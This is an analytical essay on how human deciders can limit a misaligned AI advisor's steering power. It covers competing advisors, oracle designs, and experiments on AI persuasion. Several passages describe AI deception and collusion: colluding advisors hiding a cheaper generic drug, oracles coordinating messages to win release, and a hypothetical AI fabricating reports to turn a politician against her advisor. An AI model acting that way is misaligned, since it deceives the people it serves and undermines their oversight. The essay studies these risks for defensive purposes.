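Restricting the AI's data can improve the exchange rate between possible gain and possible loss. Suppose the firm gives the system only data that might prove an offer good but could never lower its chance of being good below 25 per cent. Since forty of the hundred offers are good, the data could at best identify twenty certain successes and leave the other eighty at 25 per cent. The firm therefore authorises twenty signatures and earns at most $200,000. The worst a hostile system can do is sign twenty offers with a 25 per cent chance each, which loses $100,000 on average, so the firm now risks one dollar for every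 two it might gain.

This follows the general pattern that Fudenberg and Liang find. When the default is to refuse, the designer may limit how conclusively the data can point to harm, but never how conclusively they can point to success. The protection depends on knowing those limits, and a system that inferred more from the data than the designer thought possible would exceed them.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate to an agent whose aims differ from hers. They prove that if she is willing to delegate every possible decision, she must be ready to adopt the agent's preferences between actions once she learns what it believes and wants, which requires near-perfect alignment. To delegate one particular kind of decision, she only has to expect a better result from doing so, which depends on the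 agent's accuracy and reach (the options available to it) as well as its alignment.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Alone, she always opens it and expects 2. Bob can first learn one value that the box does not hold. If he shared her aims and decided for her, she would get 2.33 on average. But his own payoff from opening is hers plus a constant, equally likely to be +4 or −3, so he is sometimes too keen to open it and sometimes too reluctant. Letting him decide gives her only 1.92, so she does better to decide for herself. If Bob instead told her what he would have done, she would open the box even when he advised against it, because those boxes are still worth 0.25 on average. She would therefore expect 2, which is 0.08 more than if he decided but no more than she would get without his knowledge.

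An advisor's access to more options can outweigh its misalignment. In another example, Alice and Bob reason identically, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five, including the two best. She averages 0.67 per box and he averages 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 from each box as a fee. Herrmann and colleagues add that if Bob's worst option were better than her best one, she would gain even if he were trying to harm her. But wider access can also expose her to much worse options. It is also a weaker reason to delegate when an advisor could tell her about the extra boxes, so it applies mainly to opportunities she is too slow or unskilled to take herself.

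### Several advisors with different aims

If no single advisor is trustworthy, the decider might consult several and rely on their disagreements. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this can work as well as consulting one perfectly aligned advisor. They assume that the decider's payoff lies in the convex hull of the advisors' payoffs, meaning that some weighted average of the advisors' payoffs, plus a constant, differs from hers by at most ε for every action in every state.

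Suppose a doctor consults two AI systems, each built by a drug company. Both value the patient's health, but each also gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and loses 0.2 when she prescribes the rival's. The two biases cancel, so the average of the systems' payoffs equals the patient's health.

Suppose the doctor sometimes prescribes the worse drug. If either system switched to telling her everything, she would always prescribe the better one. The systems' average payoff would rise, so at least one of them would gain by switching. She therefore never prescribes the worse drug in equilibrium. With an error of ε, the same argument shows that she gets at least what an aligned advisor would give her, minus 2ε.

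The proof assumes that the doctor knows how each system responds, makes the best use of what it tells her, and could learn the best action from any one of them if it were honest. Collina and colleagues can drop the last assumption if the doctor first tests all the systems and then uses only the best one. The guarantee still depends on the systems having biases that offset one another and acting separately.

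A shared bias breaks the first of these conditions. Suppose a cheap generic drug is also available, and each system gains 0.2 from its own brand but loses nothing when the rival's brand sells. Both then have a reason to keep the doctor away from the generic. The best weighted average of their payoffs differs from her payoff by 0.05, so the guarantee falls by 0.1.

Collusion can then turn that gap into harm. Suppose that, for some patients, the generic would score 1 and either brand 0.95. If both systems are honest, each scores 1. If they agree to hide the generic's advantage and split these patients equally, each averages 0.95 + 0.1, or 1.05. The doctor still does best to follow the joint recommendation as long as such patients are rare. Either system acting alone would break the agreement, because it prefers the generic to its rival's brand. Collusion is harder when the biases cancel exactly.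 Honesty then gives the highest weighted average, so the systems cannot all gain from deceiving the doctor unless one compensates another.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the convex-hull condition is realistic. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt and under 100 rephrasings of it. The original prompt represented a person's values, and the rephrasings represented imperfectly aligned systems. A weighted average of the judgments from the rephrasings matched the original judgments much better than those from any single rephrasing did. They found the same when they used language models' answers to opinion surveys to approximate the answers of real people.

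Rephrasings are a favourable test because their errors probably scatter around the original. If the errors of a hundred systems were independent, a simple average would reduce the typical error to a tenth. If half the variance came from a flaw they all shared, averaging would still leave 71 per cent of the error. Companies that train their systems on similar text by similar methods may well produce systems with the same flaws.

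An earlier result by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) doesn't need the biases to average out. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) summarizes it as showing that an additional sender can't reduce the information the decider gets when she sees every sender's message. According to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), their work assumes that each sender alone can bring about any outcome in which the decider knows more.

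In the courtroom, the added sender could be a defence lawyer who knows as much as the prosecutor and wants acquittals. Either side can reveal everything, which lets the prosecutor secure at least thirty convictions in a hundred and lets the defence prevent any more than thirty. Each side would expose anything the other left vague, so the judge learns the truth and always decides correctly. A second prosecutor would add nothing, because both prosecutors want the 60 per cent rule and neither gains by revealing more.

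The condition is demanding because an advisor must be able to add to whatever the others disclose. Yachbes and Tardos note that the model allows the advisors' signals to depend on one another in any way. In other models, competition can be less effective. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites some in which it reduces disclosure, and *Collective Sampling* (2023) finds that advisors reveal less when they release information over time than when they commit to it all at once.

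A second opinion also loses value if the first advisor can predict it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies a decider who averages the numbers she hears without asking why anyone chose them. Suppose she thinks a project will cost $100,000, her personal AI assistant agrees, and an advisor wants her to settle on $130,000. If she weights all the estimates equally, including her own, the advisor can get that result by reporting $160,000 when she consults nobody else and $190,000 when she also consults the assistant.

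The advisor misses its target only if it doesn't know whether she will ask the assistant. If there is a one-half chance that she will, the advisor's best report is about $169,000, and she ends up at about $135,000 without the assistant and $123,000 with it. She therefore benefits from being unpredictable about when she asks, or from asking a source the advisor can't imitate. In an experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, the 69 participants did roughly average the estimates, giving about a third of the weight to their own first guess and dividing the rest between two AI recommendations.

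### Restricting how much the advisor can say

Another structural limit is to allow the advisor only a few possible messages. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) extends the prosecutor's problem to a sender limited to k messages. The limit matters only if k is smaller than both the number of states and the number of actions. The prosecutor's best rule uses only "guilty" and "innocent", so he persuades just as well when confined to one word. For yes-or-no decisions, allowing only a few messages prevents long persuasive arguments but doesn't reduce the advisor's steering share when the decider reasons correctly.

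The limit matters when there are many options. Suppose again that one of ten suppliers is good, but the manager can now refuse them all. She signs with a supplier only if she is at least 50 per cent sure that it is good. The advisor wants her to sign with one of them and doesn't care which.

With two messages, the advisor can recommend one particular supplier or none. That supplier is good a tenth of the time, and at least half of her signatures must be right, so she signs at most 20 per cent of the time. With three messages, the advisor can get her to sign 40 per cent of the time, and with four, 60 per cent. With five, it can recommend one of five suppliers every time, and she always signs because each recommendation is right half the time. The jump from 60 to 100 per cent is the largest possible, because Aybas and Turkel prove that adding one message to k messages can raise the advisor's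 payoff by at most 2 ÷ (k − 1) of its previous value, which is two-thirds when k is four.

If a good supplier earns her as much as a bad one loses, she breaks even under all these rules. The narrow channel reduces the advisor's success without improving her result, and also prevents an honest advisor from naming the right supplier every time.

The guarantee depends on counting every message that reaches the decider. Two colluding advisors with two messages each can send four combinations, which raises the signing rate from 20 to 60 per cent. Three can send eight, which is enough to make her sign every time. This works even if she makes no errors. A decider with correlation neglect, who treats the advisors' messages as independent, would also give their agreement too much weight.

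### Oracles with limited rewards or answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes restricted designs meant to remove the advisor's reason to manipulate people or its means of doing so. The paper assumes an oracle so capable that at least one of its possible answers would get it released.

Their counterfactual oracle answers a question and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Usually people then read it, and the oracle earns nothing. Occasionally a random draw hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Only unread answers earn a reward, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

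Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits responded to published forecasts. A company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error on the unread forecasts fell to zero, while its published forecasts stayed inaccurate. Users therefore lose some accuracy on questions where the answer can influence the outcome. They can also ask only questions whose correct answers will eventually become known. To learn whether a treatment works, for example, they must be prepared to carry it out when the draw hides the oracle's answer.

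The guarantee holds only if the oracle pursues nothing but its reward and can't manipulate the scoring system. The purchasing system that favours signed contracts for their own sake would still have an incentive to mislead its readers. A second oracle can also defeat the design. If staff respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle is predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. If the two are copies that value each other's rewards, the second could give whatever answer makes the first one's forecast come true.

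The low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. It can still pick an answer that makes itself true, because people read what it says. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking questions where naming an outcome brings it about. To judge the oracle's advice on which research project to fund, they suggest funding its choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results.

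This oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over many individually harmless answers. Using several oracles creates the same risk. If five bits is the longest message that people are sure is safe, each oracle has 32 possible answers, but two oracles together have 1,024, and one of those combinations might persuade the staff to release both. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first oracle's half of the answer before running the second oracle. This works only for questions where half an answer can be checked on its own.

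## Arguments about control of options, dependence and the cost of ignoring advice

In the examples so far, the decider could always fall back on a choice of her own. The judge can acquit, the purchasing manager can leave an offer unsigned, and both have as much time as they need. People who work with AI systems may have neither such an option nor enough time. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers' approval offers real protection only if they have adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action. Where one of these is missing, an advisor can gain influence even if it isn't eloquent.

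### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal has formal authority and an agent looks for projects on her behalf. Each studies the projects and learns either the value of every project or nothing. If the principal learns the values, she picks her favourite. If only the agent does, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because it is better for her on average than doing nothing and a blind choice could be disastrous. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

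Suppose the manager's favourite project would earn the firm $100,000, and the AI system's favourite would earn it $40,000 on average. The system gains 1 from its own favourite and 0.4 on average from hers. It always knows what the projects are worth, but she knows only if she has had time to study them. Without advice, she would pick her favourite if she had studied them and do nothing otherwise.

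| Chance that she has studied the projects | Firm's result with advice | Firm's result with direct action | Safety margin | Steering share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 20% | $52,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | 87% |
| 50% | $70,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | 63% |
| 80% | $88,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 | 29% |

Let E be the probability that the principal knows the projects' value, e the probability that the agent does, B her payoff from her favourite, and α the fraction of B that she gets from the agent's favourite. If we hold their efforts fixed, subtracting her payoff under delegation from her payoff with advice gives

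safety margin = E × e × (1 − α) × B

Her right to decide therefore matters only when both know what the projects are worth and want different ones. Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal with too many activities to supervise loses control and ends up endorsing many poor projects. Urgency has a similar effect. Company directors and thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to approve it. An AI system that produces proposals faster than anyone can study them would lower E in the same way.

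The principal's formal authority can also make the agent less forthcoming. Suppose he has material that would make it easier for her to study the projects herself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, he gains from sharing it only if β, the fraction of his best payoff that he gets from her favourite project, is greater than e, the probability that he learns the projects' payoffs. A misaligned AI system that nearly always learns the payoffs would therefore withhold the material. If the system had the right to decide, the principal could not overrule it, so it would lose nothing by informing her.

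These results assume that the agent's favourite is good for the principal on average. If the AI system's favourite usually lost the firm money and the manager knew it, she would refuse every proposal she hadn't studied. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case where one of the projects would hurt the principal and she can verify any evidence the agent shows her. Even if she knows nothing herself, she can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project.

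### Choosing which options the decider sees

An advisor can also choose which options the decider sees. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without having the authority to approve it.

An invented example shows how valuable this control can be. Suppose an AI system searches through n plans, and each plan's value to the system is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The decider would approve exactly one plan in ten, regardless of its value to the system. The system shows her only the plan most valuable to it among those she would approve. The best of k plans is worth k ÷ (k + 1) on average, so the system's expected value is (n/10) ÷ (n/10 + 1) when it advises and n ÷ (n + 1) when it acts directly. Without advice nothing happens, which is worth 0 to the system.

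| Plans searched | System's payoff from advising | System's payoff from direct action | Steering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 99% |

(If each plan had a separate one-in-ten chance of approval, searching ten plans would yield only 0.38, because 35 per cent of the time she would approve none of them.)

How well the decider does depends on what she checks before approving a plan. Suppose a good plan earns her $10,000 and a bad one loses her $10,000. If she approves exactly the good plans, she earns $10,000 with the system as an advisor. If the system acts directly, she loses $8,000 on average, because the plan it prefers is bad nine times in ten. The safety margin is then $18,000, even with a steering share of 99 per cent. But if she checks only whether the paperwork is complete, and one plan in ten is good both among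 those that pass and among those that fail, she loses $8,000 on average either way and the margin is zero.

The system does this well only because her approval is unrelated to its aim. If she rejected every plan it valued above 0.1, it could search a million plans and never get more than 0.1. To reject those plans, she would have to know what it wants. For example, if she suspected that it wanted control of the firm's bank accounts, she could refuse any plan that gave it access to them.

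A filter that makes occasional mistakes protects much less against a wide search than against a narrow one. Suppose the human approves every plan that the system values below 0.5, and mistakenly approves one in a hundred of the rest. If the system searches ten plans, there is only a 5 per cent chance that she approves any of the five it values most. If it searches a thousand, she will approve about five of the 500 it values most, and the best of those is worth about 0.9 to it.

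It also helps if the human decider has her own alternatives. A manager who has already found a plan worth $9,000, and can judge what other plans are worth, will turn down anything worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* adds that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores alone have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

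Park argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even when managers keep the final sign-off. His "behavioural feasible set" is the range of recommendations that a system can produce under the limits its developer has set. He defines it as every pattern of recommendations within a fixed distance of the system's pattern under neutral wording. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a model recommends an option 90 per cent of the time, its pattern has to move by at least 0.51 before it favours the alternative. At 99 per cent, the minimum is 1.61.

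Park tested this on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either continuing production or halting it. Where a model initially favoured the option closer to developers' stated values, Park then told the model about pressure from shareholders, a crisis or competitors. Meta's Llama changed its majority recommendation in 20 of 30 cases before alignment training and in 5 of 57 afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed in 15 of 60, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. In a separate ranking task, alignment training cut the share of runs in which Llama ranked shareholders first from 69 to 28 per cent, and raised the share in which it ranked customers first from 8 to 42 per cent.

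A company that relies on one of these models therefore takes on priorities that it didn't choose and may not notice. But these priorities come from the developer's training and are not evidence that the model is pursuing an aim of its own. Some are desirable, such as a firm preference for halting production at a contaminated plant. Park also wrote both options in each dilemma himself, so his results show how firmly a model prefers one option to another but not how it would behave if it wrote the options itself.

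### Dependence and the cost of refusing

A decider who knows the disclosure rule and reasons correctly can expect at least the payoff she would get without advice, but that payoff can fall as she comes to rely on the advisor. Suppose a manager would earn the firm $100,000 a year on her own and earns it $150,000 with an AI system's help. After five years without practice, she could earn only $20,000 a year alone. The advice could then deteriorate until following it earned barely more than $20,000 a year, and she would still do better to follow it than to decide alone.

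The human decider may have good reason to let her skills decline. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal gains (1 − αe) × B from knowing the projects' value herself. With the earlier figures, that is $100,000 if the AI system knows nothing and $60,000 if it always knows the answer. The better informed the system is, the less she gains from studying the projects, even though it still recommends its own favourite. Park conjectures, without measuring it, that organisations may hand over their most contested decisions first, because a system with fixed priorities settles the argument for them. He suggests that their ability to resolve such conflicts may then weaken from lack of use.

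One remedy is for the manager to decide every tenth case alone. At the start, when her work alone is worth $50,000 a year less than her work with the system, this would cost the firm about $5,000 a year. It would keep her in practice and show her what her no-advice payoff is. It works less well once the questions go beyond what she knows. If the firm starts making a machine that the AI system designed and she has never understood, she can't judge whether it needs a particular part, however often she practises.

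A decider who refuses an AI's advice can fall behind competitors who follow it, even if she keeps her skills. Cody Rushing (2026), in the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that people who distrust very capable AI systems will move more slowly and lose out to people who trust them.

This pressure shrinks the safety margin in the example of the purchasing manager, who has a hundred offers, forty of them good. Suppose the firm now also loses some business to a faster rival each time she refuses an offer. She will then require a lower probability that an offer is good before she signs, so the advisor can get more bad offers past her.

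| Cost of refusing an offer | Probability at which she signs | Most contracts the advisor can get signed | Firm's result with advice | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 80 | $0 | $200,000 |
| $1,000 | 45% | about 89 | −$100,000 | $100,000 |
| $2,000 | 40% | 100 | −$200,000 | $0 |

In every row, she does exactly as well as she would by refusing everything, so the advice itself never makes her worse off. But at a cost of $2,000 per refusal, she would sign all hundred offers even without advice, and her right to refuse is worth nothing.

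The rivals in this example gain only if trusting their AI systems is profitable. A rival with a misaligned advisor also signs bad contracts. If the losses appear within months, the cautious firm will overtake it, but if they take ten years, the cautious firm may have lost its customers by then.

### Why a misaligned AI might be extremely persuasive

Rushing combines these pressures with an account of how a misaligned AI could change people's beliefs. In the post's main example, a politician's AI system has long given her excellent advice. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The system now falsely claims that her longtime human advisor is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that the advisor has hardly been at work, a think-tank report criticises his record on foreign policy, and emails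 from constituents demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. AI systems fabricated the report and some of the emails. When she asks for evidence in the advisor's favour, the system gives her the weakest it can find.

The system doesn't need to be very eloquent to do this. It has told the politician many surprising things that turned out to be true, so she has little reason to check this one. It can also mislead her without saying anything false, by drawing attention to some facts and leaving out others. And it influences the people around her, so their agreement looks like independent confirmation. The manager could have learned to treat the ten memos on her desk as one opinion, because they had the same author. To make the same correction, the politician would have to discover that her chief of staff, a think tank and her voters had all been relying on the same AI.

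Rushing limits the argument to AI systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and make AI research a hundred times faster. It also assumes that nobody has taken precautions, that training can't easily correct the systems' aims, and that different systems may collude. Even then, Rushing claims only that the systems could persuade most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a loyal advisor, and not that they could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. Rushing has also run role-playing exercises about such systems and has the impression that most participants underestimate how persuasive the systems would be.

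### Replies to the argument

A commenter on Rushing's post compares AI systems to human technical advisors, who often exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases. These advisors have considerable influence but haven't destroyed any democracies, and the commenter expects much the same of AI as long as decision-makers don't have to defer to it on nearly everything. Rushing answers that a human advisor could rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still did most of the thinking about whether to believe the advisor. An AI system that summarises politicians' documents and conversations would take over part of that thinking.

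The two then realised they had been imagining systems of different ability. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to the more capable ones, but thought it misleading to call this persuasion. The distinction affects which precautions are worth taking, since teaching people to recognise manipulative rhetoric does little to protect someone who defers to an advisor because it is usually right.

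People can also check many claims. The politician could look up whether her advisor had attended his meetings, or ask him. A judgment that his foreign policy advice has been poor is harder to test, so a careful system would rely on such judgments. Random checks work best against repeated lies. If she investigates a random 2 per cent of the system's claims and exposes every lie she investigates, she has a 2 per cent chance of catching a single lie, but about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one of a hundred lies.

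A rival AI system could expose the lie, and competition among advisors can protect a decider well if their biases offset one another and they don't collude. Rushing thinks a second system might not want to expose the first, or might not be in a position to. Even if it exposed the lie, the politician might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. Rushing nevertheless recommends giving systems with conflicting goals the job of catching each other's lies. Rushing also recommends avoiding large shared memories across government, to make it harder for copies of one system to coordinate what they tell different officials.

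Sceptics also doubt that greater intelligence would make an advisor much more persuasive, because even the most gifted politicians seldom succeed in several political environments, and people become harder to persuade once they suspect manipulation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, but these concerned policy views and charitable donations, so they don't show whether AI could talk people into acting against their own interests. Even if there is a limit on eloquence, much of Rushing's argument would still hold, because the system it describes relies mainly on its track record and its control over what people see.

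Instilling one false belief is also far from causing a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system's plan involves twenty decisions by different people, and the system has a 90 per cent chance of steering each one, independently of the others. If the plan needs all twenty, it succeeds only 12 per cent of the time. If each decision instead does its own share of the harm, the system causes 90 per cent of the total harm on average. Rushing expects the danger to come mostly from decisions that are catastrophic only in combination. The decisions also may not be independent. For example, once the politician has dismissed her longtime advisor, he is no longer there to question what the system tells her next.

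## Experiments on how strongly AI can change beliefs and behaviour

Researchers have measured how well current AI systems can persuade people by argument alone. They instruct an AI system to defend a position, let volunteers talk to it for a few minutes, and compare their opinions with those of people who didn't talk to it.

The hardest test so far, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to talk with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed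 a neutral topic. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. They rated the proposal again after the conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. A persuader's effect is the difference between the average final rating of the people it talked to and that of the control group, adjusted for initial ratings.

The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to argue with facts and evidence. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another group came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

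| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the debaters with the AI systems in the same experiment, and the other rows use the AI average over three experiments, about 13 points.)

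The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed them the AI's instructions and what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims and were one point more persuasive, though that gain could have been due to chance. The most persuasive individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments.

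The paper is still a preprint. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their plans for the four experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. They released their data and code, but only 24 of the conversations, because the institute doesn't share transcripts. Other researchers can therefore rerun the statistics but can't check how many claims each side made or how many were true.

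### Why the AI systems won

Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

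The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants were poor at noticing the inaccurate ones. Whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The effect of the number of claims looks like correlation neglect, as with the manager's ten memos, but it may have another cause. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that each claim might add a little real support, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument a particular person finds convincing, or that people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Under all three explanations, an advisor that can write quickly would have an advantage.

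In theory, restricting what an advisor can say doesn't lower its steering share when a correct reasoner makes a yes-or-no decision. But with real people, limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages cut its effect by about 30 per cent. That reduction is useful, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

### What a shift of 13 points means

When an AI system shifts ratings by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, the number of people who change their decision depends on where they started, and it needn't be 13 in a hundred. Suppose a hundred managers rate a project and approve it if their rating is above 50. Raising every rating by 13 points would change all hundred decisions if the managers started at 45, but none if they started at 20.

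Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, instead measured the share of people who supported a policy at all, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Four AI systems arguing for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status raised that share by an average of 20 percentage points, or 20 more people in every hundred, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. But a move from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counted the same as a move from strong opposition to strong support, and participants did not have to act on their opinions. The comparison also favours AI, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words.

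### Donations, petitions and votes

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

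This is one of the few results we can convert into a steering share. An AI system that controlled the money could have donated the whole pound. If people would have given nothing without the conversation, persuasion achieved 21 per cent of what direct action would have. If they would have given 50p anyway, direct action could have added only another 50p, and the 21p added by persuasion is about 43 per cent of that. So the steering share was at least 21 per cent. We can't tell from the experiment how much worse off the decider is, because someone who gives 21p to a children's charity may be glad she did.

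The effects on petition signing were similar in size. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, where it added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions moved mainly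 among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

That makes the opinion trials a weak guide to how far an advisor could steer decisions, and they could overstate or understate it. A manager who doubts a supplier may come to think better of it and still not sign, while one who already likes the supplier may sign after just a reminder and a link to the contract.

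The main evidence on elections comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted people's candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do. The experiments measured stated preferences and intentions, not actual votes.

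### How long the effects last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on people remained a month after they had talked to it. In September 2026, the team that had tested the debaters and canvassers surveyed 2,782 of its participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. When the donors received a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced what they gave. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance.

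The fading of a persuasive effect matters little if the advisor needs only one signature today, but it matters more if the advisor is trying to change what the decider thinks of a colleague or a policy. Such an advisor may talk to the decider every working day, however, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

### Model size, training, instructions and personal data

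The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the largest on what makes an AI system persuasive. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers varied several features of the AI systems separately:

| Change to the AI system | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
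| Picking the most persuasive of many draft replies, in open models | +2.3 |
| The same method in companies' finished models | +0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | +0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A group that wanted a persuasive system would therefore not need a leading laboratory's computers.

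More persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points, and 30 per cent of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

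The false claims don't seem to have driven the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that false claims worked better than true ones after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. If so, an advisor that told no lies could be about as persuasive. A fact-checker would then give the decider little protection, and she would still have to ask what the advisor had left out.

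The benefit of arguing with facts may not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall gain. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

Studies also disagree about personal data. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some of these opponents received basic personal information about the participant. The published trial had 900 participants. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant agreeing more with her opponent were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent, a result also cited in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). If the chance of this were 50 per cent with a human opponent, it would be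 64 per cent with GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4's lead in the 2024 version was small enough that it could have been due to chance. This doesn't establish that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the underlying effects could be similar even if only one was clearly distinguishable from chance.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The estimate of 0.4 points from the 2025 experiments is based on far more people than either of these studies. But the AI systems in those experiments were given only a person's age, politics, opinion on the issue and a few similar facts. A workplace assistant may have years of the decider's messages, and the experiments didn't test what it could do with them.

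### Does persuasion rise with general capability?

Early results suggested that more capable models are more persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which newer and more capable Claude models wrote more convincing arguments than older and smaller ones. Researchers have to compare many models on the same task to find out how steeply persuasiveness rises with capability.

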